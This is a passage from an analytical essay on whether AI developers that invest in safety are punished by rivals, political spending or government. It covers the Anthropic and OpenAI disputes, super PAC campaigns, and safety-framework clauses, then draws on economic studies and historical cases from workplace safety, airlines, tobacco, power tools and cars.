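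Sacks wrote that "the real issue is not research" but Anthropic's agenda of regulating AI through Democratic states such as California, according to 404 Media. Anthropic was the only major developer to support SB 53, a Californian law that requires AI companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish their safety protocols. Consistent with this explanation, Sacks did not accuse Google, Microsoft or OpenAI of running the same strategy, though Hoffman had also listed them as responsible companies. Sacks also denied targeting Anthropic and noted that the White House had recently approved Claude for government use. Amodei responded with a long statement about "inaccurate claims", in which he took care to agree with Vice President Vance. There is no sign that Anthropic lost a customer over the exchange.

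In June 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he disagreed with almost everything said by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic (Nolan, 2025, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything*). Amodei had just suggested that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within five years. Huang claimed Amodei thought AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it, and so expensive that nobody else should. Anthropic replied that it had never said this (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic fires back at Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*). By August, Amodei was calling Huang's claim an "outrageous lie" (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*).

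Huang's later remarks were milder. Asked in March 2026 how Anthropic could have handled the Pentagon better, he said that "warning is good, scaring is less good", according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia’s Huang Urges Tech Leaders to Avoid AI Fearmongering* (2026). In July he said that some companies hoped for regulations "to their advantage", without naming any, according to Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026).

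Nvidia sells chips to both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it gains when more companies build AI and when the public is relaxed about it. It also wants to sell to China, and Amodei said in January 2026 that letting it export advanced chips there was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Nvidia could resent that remark without disliking safety testing. It has also kept supplying Anthropic and in November 2025 announced an investment of up to $10 billion in it, which is evidence against a wish to punish the company.

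Statements like these are the weakest evidence of punishment. They cost the speaker almost nothing, and they went in both directions.

### Money against a legislator

Political spending is better evidence of hostility because somebody has to pay for it. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a US political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money to candidates. It started in August 2025 and copied Fairshake, a committee funded by the cryptocurrency industry that had helped to unseat Senator Sherrod Brown, according to Fortune (2025). The group said it had raised $125 million by the end of that year, according to an article reposted by the Office of Rep. Lieu (2026). That total covers a whole network, and the main committee's own filing showed $50.3 million, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026).

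The largest donors to Leading the Future are the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, who gave $25 million together. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports these sums.

The committee's first big target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, a law on the safety of frontier models, and was running for Congress in Manhattan. Newsday (2026) attributes the campaign to anger at his AI legislation. Bloomberg's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) reports that Leading the Future's side had already spent $1.1 million against him by February 2026, when a group backed by Anthropic spent its first $450,000 supporting him. The attack therefore wasn't a response to that group's spending on the race, but it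 may have been a response to Anthropic's earlier support for state AI laws. Adam Kovacevich, who used to work on policy at Google, told Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, that the committee would probably not exist if Anthropic hadn't been promoting those laws.

The two sides' spending and results in the 2026 elections, as NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) gives them, were:

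| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Wants | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Spent on the Bores race | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |
| Spent in all | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates who won | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |

Rogelberg gives $19 million for Bores's side, a figure that includes other committees in favour of AI safety.

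Bores lost the June primary to Micah Lasher by 35% to 39%, with 85% of votes counted, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026). The $8 million probably did not decide the result. Lasher was the favourite, former mayor Michael Bloomberg had given $10 million to support him, and AI money for Bores was about double the AI money against him. Lasher also promised to pursue the same AI rules as Bores, and told both companies that he wouldn't take his cues from them.

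The spending against Bores may have been meant mainly to warn other politicians. Bores said in his concession speech that powerful people had wanted "to make me an example", according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. Kovacevich similarly reads the spending as a signal that any politician who leads a push for AI regulation without the industry's input will become a target.

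If so, the signal was not very effective. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported no sign in the result that future candidates would shy away from AI safety. In November voters elected Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who had each written a major state AI law. Sherrod Brown, the senator whose defeat had been the model for the enterprise, also won after campaigning on voters' unease about data centres, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (2026). Leading the Future backed 41 winners, but many of them held safe seats. Contested general-election races accounted for just 5% of the two networks' direct spending, according to an analysis by The Intercept relayed by HR NEWS.

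The campaign against Bores also brought in money for the other side. According to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), the group said at the end of June that it had raised over $80 million, $20 million of it in the previous ten days, and its organisers credited a backlash against this kind of spending. They had an interest in saying so, but the primary did fall within those ten days.

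### How far OpenAI was involved

The donations came from Brockman, not OpenAI. OpenAI stated in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), published three weeks before the primary, that it had given nothing to any super PAC, that Brockman had acted in a personal capacity, and that no outside group spoke for it.

Transformer found reasons to doubt that OpenAI and the committee, Leading the Future, were fully separate. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, had advised on setting up the committee. Nathan Leamer, who runs the committee's non-profit arm, Build American AI, wrote in a text message that four entities funded him and "OpenAI is just one of them". Leading the Future and OpenAI both deny that OpenAI paid. Leamer may have been using the company's name as shorthand for Brockman, its president, which would fit both the message and the denials. On this evidence, the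 president of a rival developer helped to pay for the campaign and a senior colleague helped to design the organisation that ran it, but this does not show that the company itself attacked anyone.

OpenAI's employees objected to the super PAC. They pressed Lehane about it at a tense meeting in May, and their protests grew after the Bores race. *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that Brockman and his wife had promised $50 million in all. In the autumn, Brockman told staff that he had no plans to give the second half because the matter had become "so much of a distraction", according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) bases its account of the retreat on internal Slack messages. If researchers can make their company's president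 withhold $25 million, anyone at an AI company who wants to attack safety advocates has to consider opposition from their own staff. The models of punishment leave this out because they treat each player as a single actor.

### What Anthropic paid for

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. When it announced the first gift, Anthropic (2026) argued that "vast resources" had gone to organisations opposed to AI safeguards, and listed export controls on chips among the policies it wanted. When it announced the second, Anthropic (2026) said that neither gift could be used to influence the election of any candidate.

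The restriction matters less than it seems to, because a group that receives $40 million for public education can put more of its other money into elections. NDTV Profit also lists Amodei among Public First's funders, without giving an amount. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports that half of Public First Action's $80 million came from Anthropic, but it appears to compare both of Anthropic's gifts with a total from before the second. Anthropic's share was about a quarter at the end of June and at most 40% after July. The group doesn't publish its donors, although its co-founder says they include employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

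The $40 million is about 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue over the year to September 2026. Rivals' political spending may not have forced Anthropic to spend it, since the company wants laws that don't yet exist and might have paid for lobbying even without an opponent.

### Subpoenas to campaign groups

In 2025, during its legal fight with Musk over its plan to change its non-profit structure, OpenAI sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents) to at least seven non-profit groups that had criticised it, by NBC News's count. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a small group that had campaigned for the Californian AI safety bill SB 53, said that a sheriff's deputy came to his home with a subpoena that covered his private messages about the bill. OpenAI said that it wanted to find out whether Musk was behind its critics. It had some reason to ask, because Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side of the case,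 but messages about SB 53 have little to do with that lawsuit.

The subpoenas are evidence that a developer was willing to make life harder for people who campaign for safety rules. They don't show a developer punishing a more careful competitor, because none of these groups develops AI. One of the groups, the Midas Project, later helped expose anonymous X accounts run by a contractor of Build American AI.

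### The business that Anthropic lost

When the Pentagon broke with Anthropic in February 2026, OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours. Taking a contract that a competitor has refused is ordinary business, and OpenAI would have had the same reason to take it if Anthropic had refused it over price.

OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon may still have hurt Anthropic's position, because a supplier's refusal puts pressure on a buyer only if the buyer has no alternative. Hegseth had told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers without such concerns, and OpenAI's quick signature proved that there was at least one. If every leading developer had insisted on the same two limits, the Pentagon would have had to accept them or do without the best models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had asked the Pentagon to offer his company's terms to all developers. He later conceded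 that the deal had looked opportunistic.

In court, much of the industry took Anthropic's side. The 38 employees of AI companies who warned Judge Lin about the effect on open discussion included people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Microsoft, which has invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did the trade association CCIA. All of them had an interest in the outcome, because a government that can blacklist one supplier over a contract term can do the same to others. Still, their choice to speak up suggests that these supporters did not want Anthropic punished for its caution.

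### Pressure without an attacker

A developer can also lower its standards in response to a rival's actions, even when neither is hostile to the other. Some safety frameworks allow for this. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 states that if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards", OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks in the world had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

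The clause, which critics treated as a retreat, resembled one Anthropic had written six months earlier. A footnote to Anthropic's October 2024 policy allowed it to lower its required safeguards if another developer reached the same dangerous capability without equivalent protection, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the danger.

Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 100, four developers score 80, and a fifth releases a dangerous model with safeguards that score 30. Under a clause like OpenAI's, each of the four may then drop to 31. The clause limits the race to the bottom, because none of the four may lower its safeguards first or go below the fifth. But one careless company, even an unsuccessful one, is enough to let all the others lower theirs.

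In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Race models predict this behaviour. In *Racing to the precipice*, a leader whose capability everyone knows takes precautions only in proportion to its lead.

A company that decides not to pause because it expects to lose ground never suffers that loss, so its accounts will show no penalty even though competition has reduced its safety spending. Anthropic has no visible losses partly because it gave up the promise most likely to cause them.

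These texts don't directly determine what either company did later. Anthropic paused some training in the summer of 2026 and postponed more in November, even though its new policy gave it more freedom to continue than the old one had. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI said in August that it would rewrite its safety rules, so its clause may not last.

### Rivals that followed

Competitors also push each other towards more caution. The spread of safety frameworks after 2023 is one example, though several causes could explain it. A more recent example is support for AI legislation. Early in 2026 OpenAI supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. After employees complained, it withdrew its support, endorsed a much stronger bill, SB 315, and proposed that SB 315, the RAISE Act and SB 53 could set the standard for federal law. Build American AI then endorsed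 SB 315, and Leading the Future, which had spent millions opposing the RAISE Act's sponsor, endorsed that act.

This happened within about a year of Sacks's attack on Anthropic for promoting such laws. In September Altman and Musk also publicly endorsed Amodei's call for a slower pace. Endorsements commit a company to little, and a company may back a state law mainly to get a uniform federal one in its place. But Transformer's account suggests that OpenAI's own staff did more to change the company's position than any competitor did, which supports Amodei's claim that researchers carry safety practices from one developer to another.

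### Applying the definition of antisocial punishment

An attack on a developer counts as antisocial punishment only if the attacker loses something by making it, the target is at least as careful as the attacker, and the target's safety work is the reason for the attack.

| Act | Cost to whoever did it | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Sacks's and Huang's criticism | Almost none | Anthropic's lobbying and warnings |
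| Campaign against Bores | $8 million | The sponsor of a safety law |
| OpenAI's subpoenas | Legal fees and bad publicity | Campaign groups |
| OpenAI's Pentagon agreement | None, since it gained work | No one |
| Clauses tied to rivals' conduct | None | No one |

No act in the table meets all three conditions. Amazon's reported warning about Fable 5 doesn't either, because it concerned safeguards that were too weak. It is also hard to say who contributes more, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures for their safety computing measure different things.

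The campaign against Bores is the closest case to the experiments in which players punish the top contributor. Its donors spent heavily to oppose the person who had done most to raise the standard in New York. Its backers also endorsed his law while opposing him, which suggests that they wanted to discourage others from taking the lead and didn't merely dislike the law. But several donors had invested in companies on which the law would have imposed costs, so they had a financial reason to oppose Bores from the start. The committee may then have changed its view of the law only because OpenAI did. Bores was also a legislator, not a developer, and Anthropic lost nothing directly when he was defeated.

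Pleasant and Barclay expected people in real competition to punish contributors indirectly, and US campaign law offers a convenient way to do it. Build American AI doesn't have to name its donors, and its contractor's accounts on X hid who was paying for them. A developer that wanted to punish a more careful rival could work through such a group, and the attack would look to outsiders like an argument about regulation.

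## What studies of other industries find

There are too few AI companies for a good statistical test of whether safety spending hurts them. Older industries have thousands of firms and decades of records, which economists have used to study whether safer firms do worse and whether firms that are short of money become less safe. Most of the studies concern workplace injuries, which many American employers must record. None of the studies tests whether rivals or officials deliberately punish safer firms, so they are mainly evidence about whether competition penalises safety and whether safety is profitable.

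### Firms with injuries lasted longer in Oregon

The clearest evidence that safety hurts a firm comes from *The Tension Between Worker Safety and Organization Survival* (2020), in which Pagell and colleagues followed more than 100,000 organisations in Oregon from 1989 to 2014. They measured safety by disabling claims, which workers file after an injury that keeps them off work for at least three days or is likely to disable them permanently. They counted an organisation as surviving for as long as it kept operating, even under a new owner.

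Organisations with injury claims survived up to 56% longer than those without, according to Fisher College of Business' *Worker safety negatively relates to organizational survival, study finds*. The result surprised most of the research team, who had expected safe workplaces to attract and keep better staff.

The effect of claims on survival depended on an organisation's size. Among organisations with more than 100 employees, those with claims were more likely to survive unless the claims cost over $9 million in a quarter, a level hardly any would ever reach. Organisations with fewer than 30 employees gained little or nothing from having claims, and high claims tended to shorten the lives of young, small or fast-growing organisations. Rosbach (2020) reports in *Older, larger companies benefit from not investing in worker safety, study finds* that the researchers concluded that firms are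 unlikely to harm workers on purpose, but that preventing all harm costs them more than allowing some of it. Rosbach also writes that the data refute the idea that better safety improves profits, which goes too far because the study measured survival, not profits.

The study's main weakness is that it counted injuries and had no data on what firms spent on safety. An organisation may have no claims because it was careful or lucky, or because it had little work. A factory whose orders are drying up runs fewer shifts, so it injures fewer people, and it is also more likely to close. The researchers controlled for growth, output per worker and industry, partly with indirect measures, which should remove some of this effect but perhaps not all. An invented example shows how misleading the rest could be:

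| | With claims | Average life | Without claims | Average life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 busy firms | 80 firms | 18 years | 20 firms | 20 years |
| 100 struggling firms | 20 firms | 4 years | 80 firms | 6 years |
| All 200 firms | 100 firms | 15.2 years | 100 firms | 8.8 years |

Here, claims shorten the life of both kinds of firm by two years. Firms with claims still last 73% longer on average, because most of them are busy firms, which last longer.

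*Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) found that injuries and violations of safety rules at American metal mines rose substantially when world metal prices rose. Stopping work for a repair costs a mine more when each tonne sells for more. When mines had more cash but no extra reason to produce, injuries fell. Some of the Oregon firms may likewise have had more injuries and survived longer because business was good.

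### Random inspections in California

*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) came closer to a real experiment. Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, inspected randomly chosen workplaces in dangerous industries. The study compared 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces in the same industry and region. After the inspections, the inspected firms had 9.4% fewer injuries than the comparison group would predict, and their injury claims cost 26% less. The improvement lasted at least five years.

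In testimony to Congress under the same title, Levine (2012) gave these estimates of how the inspections affected the firms' business:

| | Estimated effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | +2.7% | −0.5% to +5.8% |
| Payroll | +0.5% | −2.0% to +3.0% |
| Sales | +0.2% | −8.4% to +8.8% |

By 2006, about 18 of the inspected firms (4.4%) had closed, compared with about 23 of the others (5.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. A rough calculation from these numbers suggests that inspections could have lowered the closure rate by as much as four percentage points or raised it by as much as two. The study is good evidence against large losses of jobs or pay, but an 8% fall in the inspected firms' sales could have gone undetected.

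Levine described the study as a randomised trial, the "gold standard" of evidence. A review by the US Department of Labor rated the evidence as only moderate, because the researchers did not know which workplaces had been in the draw and had to construct the comparison group themselves. The lower rating is fairer, although the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections. The study is still more convincing on cause and effect than the one from Oregon, which used no randomisation.

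### How both results can be right

The two studies mostly cover different kinds of firm. The Californian firms had a single site each and averaged 34 employees. In Oregon, organisations slightly smaller than that gained little or nothing from having claims, and large, old ones gained the most. The findings therefore hardly conflict on small firms, and the Californian study provides no evidence about large ones.

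The Californian and Oregon studies also concern different amounts of safety. Inspectors make a firm fix the faults they can see, many of which are cheap to fix. Preventing every injury can cost far more. Suppose a workplace has ten injuries a year, each costing it $30,000. Guard rails that cost $10,000 a year and prevent one injury save the firm a net $20,000 a year. A redesigned production line that prevents the other nine saves $270,000 a year in injury costs but costs $500,000 a year, so the firm loses $230,000 a year. Both studies' results could be true of this workplace.

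Another difference is whether the firm chose its safety measures. Firms that volunteer for extra safety measures differ from other firms in ways that also affect how well they do. Levine gives the example of the Voluntary Protection Programs, a federal scheme that admits only workplaces with below-average injury rates. Its members would look safe even if the scheme did nothing. Random inspections largely avoid this problem.

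In the two studies, safety looked more harmful where firms chose it than where inspectors imposed it. In theory the reverse should hold, because a firm that cares about profit volunteers only for measures that pay, while an inspector may also impose ones that don't. But many of the Oregon organisations without claims may not have chosen safety, and may just have been lucky or short of work. Inspectors may also point out cheap improvements that managers had overlooked.

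Enforcement usually protects a careful firm by holding its rivals to the same standard. That can't explain the Californian result, because Cal/OSHA's draw sent inspectors to some firms and not to their competitors. The inspected firms had to make improvements that their rivals could put off, yet they suffered no detectable loss. This is fairly good evidence that a small firm can become moderately safer than its rivals without heavy losses.

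Firms that survive for decades are also a poor guide to how an average firm would fare. A serious accident can bankrupt a young company, which then disappears from later records. The large, old firms that survived the claims against them could afford to pay. A start-up that copied their approach to safety might do much worse.

### Firms under financial pressure

Other economists have asked the opposite question, whether a firm's finances affect its safety. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) argues that safety spending is especially easy to cut because its benefits are slow to arrive and hard to measure. Few companies track what they spend on it. One that did, the oil driller Patterson-UTI, estimated that it spent $150 million on training and safety improvements between 2001 and 2010, or 7% of its total income.

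Cohn and Wardlaw matched injury records from 25,380 American workplaces to the accounts of the 2,251 companies that owned them, for 2002 to 2009. When a company's debt rose by 22 percentage points relative to its assets (one standard deviation, a measure of the typical spread between companies), its workplaces had 5.6% more injuries the next year. Debt might be a sign of something else, such as bad management, so they also examined three events that changed the cash available to some companies but not to others:

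| Event | Companies it affected | Injuries after a one-standard-deviation change in cash flow |
|---|---|---|
| Tax break in 2004 on profits brought home | Those with foreign profits | 8.7% fewer when cash rose |
| Credit crisis of 2007–08 | Those with a lot of debt falling due | 11.9% more when cash fell |
| Swings in oil prices | Oil producers, at their non-oil workplaces | 8.4% fewer when cash rose |

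Each test has faults. Injury rates in the two groups were already following different trends before the credit crisis, and the oil test covers only 150 affected workplaces at 19 companies. But it is hard to think of another single cause that would produce the same pattern in all three tests. Cohn and Wardlaw acknowledge that an earlier study by Filer and Golbe found fewer safety violations at firms with more debt. That study had a small sample, and a firm can cut safety in ways that injure people without breaking a rule.

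*Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) found a similar pattern among 35 American airlines between 1957 and 1986. When an airline's profit margin was 7.6 percentage points higher, it had 7.4% fewer accidents the following year, or 3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42 at the rates of the early 1980s. Because Rose used the previous year's profits, the cost of the accidents can't explain the link. Her basic estimate narrowly missed the usual threshold of statistical significance, but it became stronger when she compared each airline with its own record over time. The link was clearest among the smaller airlines. There was no clear effect on accidents at the largest, perhaps because regulators watch large airlines more closely.

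According to BYU, a later study by Madsen of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 found that they were safest when their finances were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. One possible reason is that an airline just short of its profit target gains most from a small saving.

*Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) also found more injuries when firms were under pressure to meet stock-market analysts' profit forecasts. Across 868 firms from 2002 to 2011, injury rates were 5% to 15% higher in periods when a firm met or barely beat its forecast, according to Metroforensics (2017). About one worker in 24 was injured or fell ill at these firms, against one in 27 at firms that missed the forecast or beat it comfortably (OHS Insider, *New Study Finds Efforts to Meet Financial Benchmarks May Undermine Safety*). Missing a forecast can be expensive; eBay's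 shares, for example, once fell 22% when it missed one by a single cent, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017).

The extra injuries were associated with heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending. This is only a correlation, and a late rush of orders might both injure workers and help a firm meet its forecast. But if such rushes explained the pattern, firms that comfortably beat their forecasts should have had even more injuries, and they had fewer.

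Lenders can have a similar effect. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that safety gets worse when a firm breaks the terms of a loan and its creditors press it to cut costs. But outside attention can improve safety. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports fewer injuries at firms followed by more analysts, especially where the firm's own governance is weak or few workers in the industry belong to unions. Managers also discuss safety more often on earnings calls when more analysts take part. Their questions make safety cuts harder to hide, even though their forecasts may tempt managers to make them.

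These studies show that managers under pressure treat safety as a cost they can postpone, but not that postponing it is profitable in the long run. Cohn and Wardlaw found some evidence that it isn't. In their data, a one-standard-deviation rise in a company's injury rate went with a fall in its value equal to 6.1% of the book value of its assets. That is a smaller share of market value for a company worth more than its books show. Past injuries predicted a lower value but future injuries did not, which is some evidence that injuries reduce value rather than the reverse. This is hard to reconcile with the Oregon result, though a firm can lose value and still survive just as long.

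### What carries over to AI

Factories and AI developers differ most in who pays for the harm. An injured worker costs the employer money through insurance, lost production and the higher wages that people demand for dangerous work. Cohn and Wardlaw put the total at very roughly $100,000 per injury. So for a factory, *b*, the part of the benefit of safety spending that returns to the firm, is a substantial share of *B*, the benefit to everyone.

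Levine's testimony allows a rough estimate of that share. He calculated that one inspection saves an employer and its insurer $98,000 to $197,000 over five years, and about $230,000 in total once employees' lost earnings are included. On these figures, the employer and its insurer receive roughly 40% to 85% of the benefit. Their true share is probably lower, because the total leaves out pain and suffering. The two estimates also rest on different methods, and much of the employer's estimated saving is based on a survey in which executives guessed their indirect costs.

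An AI developer would recover much less from a safeguard that stops a user from attacking a stranger's network than an employer does from protecting its own workers. The stranger does not work for the developer and can't ask it for higher pay, and may never find out which model the attacker used. A measure that paid for itself in a Californian workshop could therefore be a net loss for a developer. University College Dublin (2020) quotes Pagell as saying that cautious firms "put their own survival at risk by better protecting the rest of us". His data cover only harm to a firm's own workers. If protecting workers shortens a firm's life, protecting outsiders should be even harder to sustain without a law or a liability rule.

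Airlines are closer to the case where customers bear the risk themselves. Savage notes that they still rarely compete openly on safety, and attributes this to market failures that leave the mainstream carriers much alike. Passengers care a great deal about crashes but struggle to tell which airline is safer. Business customers have the same difficulty with AI models, so they may not pay a safer developer more, even though they would suffer from a failure.

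The findings on financial pressure probably carry over better, because they depend on managers' incentives that AI companies share. If analysts publish forecasts of a developer's profits, its testing budget may be at greatest risk in quarters when its profits are just short of the forecast. The mining study is more worrying for the whole industry. A boom gives developers more money for safety, but it also increases the sales they lose by delaying a release or using chips for monitoring. In the mines, the second effect was stronger, and if AI follows the same pattern, safety will suffer most during booms, when developers have the most money to spend on it.

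Safety is also hard to measure. Rose warned that safety-conscious airlines may report more of their minor incidents than careless ones do, so she relied mainly on accidents, which are hard to conceal. AI companies have a lot of discretion over which incidents they disclose, so a count of disclosures could make the most open developer look like the most dangerous. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) point out that voluntary workplace standards require only certain procedures, so certification doesn't establish that a firm is safer. Likewise, having a safety framework doesn't establish that an AI developer is safer.

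These studies are most useful for judging everyday measures, such as filters and routine testing, where developers compete for ordinary sales. They provide very little evidence about a delay long enough to decide which company builds the most powerful AI first, because none of the industries studied resembles a race for one enormous prize. A sawmill that stops for a week to repair a saw loses a week's output, but it doesn't lose the whole timber market to its rivals.

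## Cases where industries or officials acted against a safer firm

Unlike records of injuries and closures, lawsuits and official inquiries can sometimes show whether anyone set out to hurt a careful firm, because lawyers can question executives under oath and demand their messages. The best-known cases involve cars, cigarettes, power tools and nuclear power, although several ended before a court decided who was right.

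### Agreements not to go further

In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association over smog. The federal government had encouraged carmakers to work together on devices that clean exhaust fumes, but the department claimed that they had cooperated to hold the devices back, from as early as 1953 (Time, *Autos: Cooperation or Conspiracy*). It alleged that they had conspired to end competition in developing, making and installing the equipment, and in buying patents on it (*United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Association*, 1969). If so, no carmaker had to fear that a rival would bring out a cleaner car first.

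No court tested the claim, because after eight months of negotiation the companies accepted a consent decree, a settlement that a judge approves and can enforce. They admitted nothing and paid no fine. The decree barred them from sharing confidential information about emission controls and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators on safety and emission standards, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982). In 1981 the department agreed not to renew the decree. The court approved this, then withdrew its approval because the two sides had not followed the procedure the law requires. In 1982 they agreed on a modified judgment, again without a trial.

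In July 2021 the European Commission found that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had colluded on the cleaning of nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust, and it fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million. All three companies acknowledged taking part, according to IAAF's *European Commission fines car manufacturers €875 million for restricting competition* (2021). Diesel cars can inject a fluid called AdBlue to break down these gases. The companies agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks and exchanged commercially sensitive information (JURIST's *European Commission imposes €875 million fine on BMW, Volkswagen*, 2021). A bigger tank lets a car clean more exhaust between refills but takes up more space. Margrethe Vestager, then head of EU competition policy, said the companies had the technology to do better than the law required but avoided competing on it.

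The Commission had never before treated collusion on technical development as a cartel. It cut every fine by 20% because the theory was new, according to Reed Smith's *EC imposes 875 million cartel fine on car manufacturers* (2021). Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million by revealing the cartel.

Neither case involved action against a safer firm, because such agreements are meant to prevent any firm from becoming safer than the rest. The European case still suggests that safety can pay. If cleaner exhaust could only lose a carmaker money, each would have stayed at the legal minimum without an agreement. Presumably the companies thought that one of them might otherwise go further, either to win customers or to please regulators, who could then have tightened the limit for everyone.

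### A threat and a possible boycott

In the tobacco and power-tool cases, one company did have a safer product, and its rivals allegedly tried to stop it.

Liggett, a small American cigarette maker, spent more than $15 million and tested over 200 additives to find one that made smoke less carcinogenic, according to the Media Awareness Project's *Trial May Shed Light On Demise Of 'Safer' Cigarette*. Its researchers settled on a treatment that included traces of the metal palladium. In tests where tar was painted on animals' skin, the treatment reduced cancerous tumours by up to 100%, the Los Angeles Times (1998) reported. Liggett obtained its first patent in 1977, by which time its market share had fallen from over 20% to under 3%. The company thought the new cigarette, XA, could quickly win 2% of the market, which would have raised its total sales by at least two-thirds if none of those sales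 came from its own brands. It bought large stocks of palladium but never put XA on sale.

In its 1999 lawsuit against the tobacco companies, the US government alleged that Brown & Williamson, a competitor, had threatened Liggett's "very existence" if it sold XA. The company had also allegedly threatened to exclude Liggett from the Tobacco Institute, the industry's trade association, and from the companies' agreements to defend lawsuits jointly. According to the government, Brown & Williamson feared that selling a safer cigarette would amount to admitting that ordinary ones were unsafe. SourceWatch's *Project XA* takes these allegations from the government's proposed findings, not from a court ruling.

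Liggett also had its own reasons to drop XA. Its executives worried that selling a safer cigarette would imply that its traditional ones were unsafe. XA would also have been hard to advertise without making health claims. The threat, if it happened, may only have settled a question that Liggett's lawyers were already asking. Tests on animal skin also do not establish that XA would have been safer for smokers.

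In 1999 Stephen Gass, a patent lawyer, invented SawStop, a brake that stops a table saw's blade when it touches skin, and he offered it to the main manufacturers. By January 2002 Ryobi had signed a preliminary licence, and Black & Decker and Bosch were negotiating theirs. By June all three had withdrawn.

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit's *SD3 II LLC v. Black & Decker (U.S.) Incorporated* (2018) recounts why SawStop believed this happened. In October 2000 a Black & Decker official warned Gass that if he asked the federal product-safety agency to make the brake compulsory, the industry "would get together and squish" his company. A few months later, another Black & Decker representative gave a talk on how saw makers could keep evidence about the brake out of injury lawsuits. SawStop's vice president took this to mean that if no manufacturer adopted the brake, all of them could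 tell juries it wasn't viable. In 2001 the members of the Power Tool Institute, a trade group, met without SawStop and voted to pool their test data and develop a competing technology.

SawStop did not sue until 2014. The next year the appeals court let it pursue the boycott claim against the three groups of manufacturers, but dismissed its claim that the industry had corrupted the setting of safety standards (Justia's *SD3, LLC v. Black & Decker*, 2015). The saw makers argued that the brake was commercially unproven and that SawStop wanted unreasonable royalties, according to Pro Remodeler's *SawStop antitrust lawsuit gets Supreme Court boost*. In 2018 the same court ended the case because SawStop had known enough to sue by 2003, so the four-year limit had run out by 2007.

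The boycott claim therefore never went to trial. The judges referred freely to collusion in their 2018 ruling, but at that stage they had to read the evidence in SawStop's favour, so the ruling does not establish that a boycott took place. Companies facing a high royalty might well pool their research to avoid paying it, and the Justice Department published a notice of their joint venture in 2003. It is harder to find an innocent explanation for all three breaking off talks within about six months, when one had already signed. SawStop survived by making its own saws, and its owner sold the company while the appeal was under way.

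Fear of lawsuits played a part in both cases. An injured user has a better chance of winning if a safer design was already on the market. Suppose a saw maker faces 100 claims a year, each worth $200,000. If no company sells a saw with a brake, it loses 10% of the claims and pays $2 million a year. If a competitor starts selling one and the saw maker then loses 40%, it pays $8 million. The competitor's safer saw costs it an extra $6 million a year, even if it loses no customers. Liability is a common way to encourage companies to be careful, but here it gives the less careful ones a reason to keep a safer product off the market.

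### An inquiry into four carmakers

In July 2019 Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen announced they would meet emission limits agreed with California, stricter than the national limits the Trump administration was planning. The administration called the deal a "PR stunt", according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. closes antitrust probe of automakers over emissions deal*. Within weeks the Justice Department was examining whether the four had broken antitrust law. It closed the inquiry in February 2020 without taking action (Shepardson, 2020, *U.S. ends antitrust probe of four automakers over California emissions deal*).

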